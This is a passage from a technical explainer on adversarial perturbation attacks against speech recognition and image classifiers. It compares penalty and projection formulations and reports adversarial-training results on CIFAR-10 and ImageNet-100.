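Here ℓ is the recognition loss for the target sentence, and τ is a threshold in decibels that the attack lowers as it succeeds. The L2 term gives every sample a useful gradient, while the threshold limits the largest change.

The same approach works on the two-pixel example. Without a cap, the smallest L2 perturbation is about (0.525, 0.472). With a cap of 0.51 it is (0.51, 0.489), and with a cap of 0.5 it is (0.5, 0.5), the L-infinity optimum. The cap limits each sample to a range, so clipping can enforce it. The remedy for the oscillation therefore relies partly on clipping, which PGD also uses.

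The Lagrangian part of the attack is more useful for controlling the transcription. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explains that the usual recognition loss keeps adding distortion to parts of the recording where the attack already works. Carlini and Wagner therefore introduced a loss with a separate weight c_i for each output token, similar to how ALMA prox gives each pixel its own multiplier.

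*WaveGuard* (2021), a later paper that tests a defence, also penalises distortion, but it starts with a cap of 500 in sample units and multiplies the cap by 0.8 after each success. Each step lowers the cap by about 1.9 dB, so the last cap the attack meets can be up to 25% above the smallest possible one. The penalty may still bring the perturbation itself well below the cap.

*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) restates the attack without the L2 term. In its formula, τ is how many decibels quieter than the recording the perturbation must be. The paper says that lowering τ strengthens the constraint, but under this formula, raising τ strengthens it.

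Other audio attacks use projection alone. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports that PGD with an L2 budget is effective in practice. Its attack weights the gradient so that the perturbation falls where the user's audio hides it. These weights account for human hearing, so the attack needs no perceptual constraint.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a new attack on every image in each pass through the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes require 5 million attacks. With ten PGD steps per attack, this takes 50 million gradient steps. The full Carlini–Wagner search, at up to 200,000 steps per image, would take up to 20,000 times as many.

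Azizmalayeri and Rohban made a Lagrangian attack fast enough for training by giving up the search for a penalty weight. Their attack takes five gradient steps on

maximise J(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂,

where J is a loss based on the difference between logits. All images share the same schedule, in which λ rises and the step size falls. Each step takes about as long as a PGD step, so the attack needs half the time of ten-step PGD. That saving comes from the number of steps, though, and five-step PGD would be just as fast.

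The fixed penalty lets the size of the perturbation vary. Images that the network classifies confidently receive large perturbations, and images that it confidently misclassifies receive almost none. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way averaged 55.4% accuracy against attacks absent from its training, compared with 49.4% for the next best method. Against L-infinity attacks at 8/255, however, its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 53.4% for a network trained with L-infinity PGD. On ImageNet-100, at 4/255, the figures were 46.5% and 50.4%.

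Smaller perturbations aren't necessarily better for training. Azizmalayeri and Rohban also trained a network with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was so slow that they used only three CIFAR-10 classes. This network's robust accuracy fell faster than the other networks' as the L2 budget of the test attack grew. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attribute the faster drop to training on minimal perturbations, which barely cross the decision boundary.

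A poor attack can also stall training, as Liang and colleagues show with a one-parameter example. The attacker chooses x′ between −1 and 1 to maximise max(θx′, 0)², and the trainer then adjusts θ to reduce the result. At θ = 1 the best attack is x′ = 1, but x′ = 0 is also stationary. The gradient with respect to θ is zero there, so θ does not change. A stationarity test would not detect this failure, but a random start would avoid it half the time.

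Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PyGRANSO is too slow for training. The existing training method for perceptual distances, which have no simple projection, uses Fast-LPA, a ten-step penalty attack. Azizmalayeri and Rohban's L2 penalty was even faster, and the network trained with it was more robust on average to unseen attacks.
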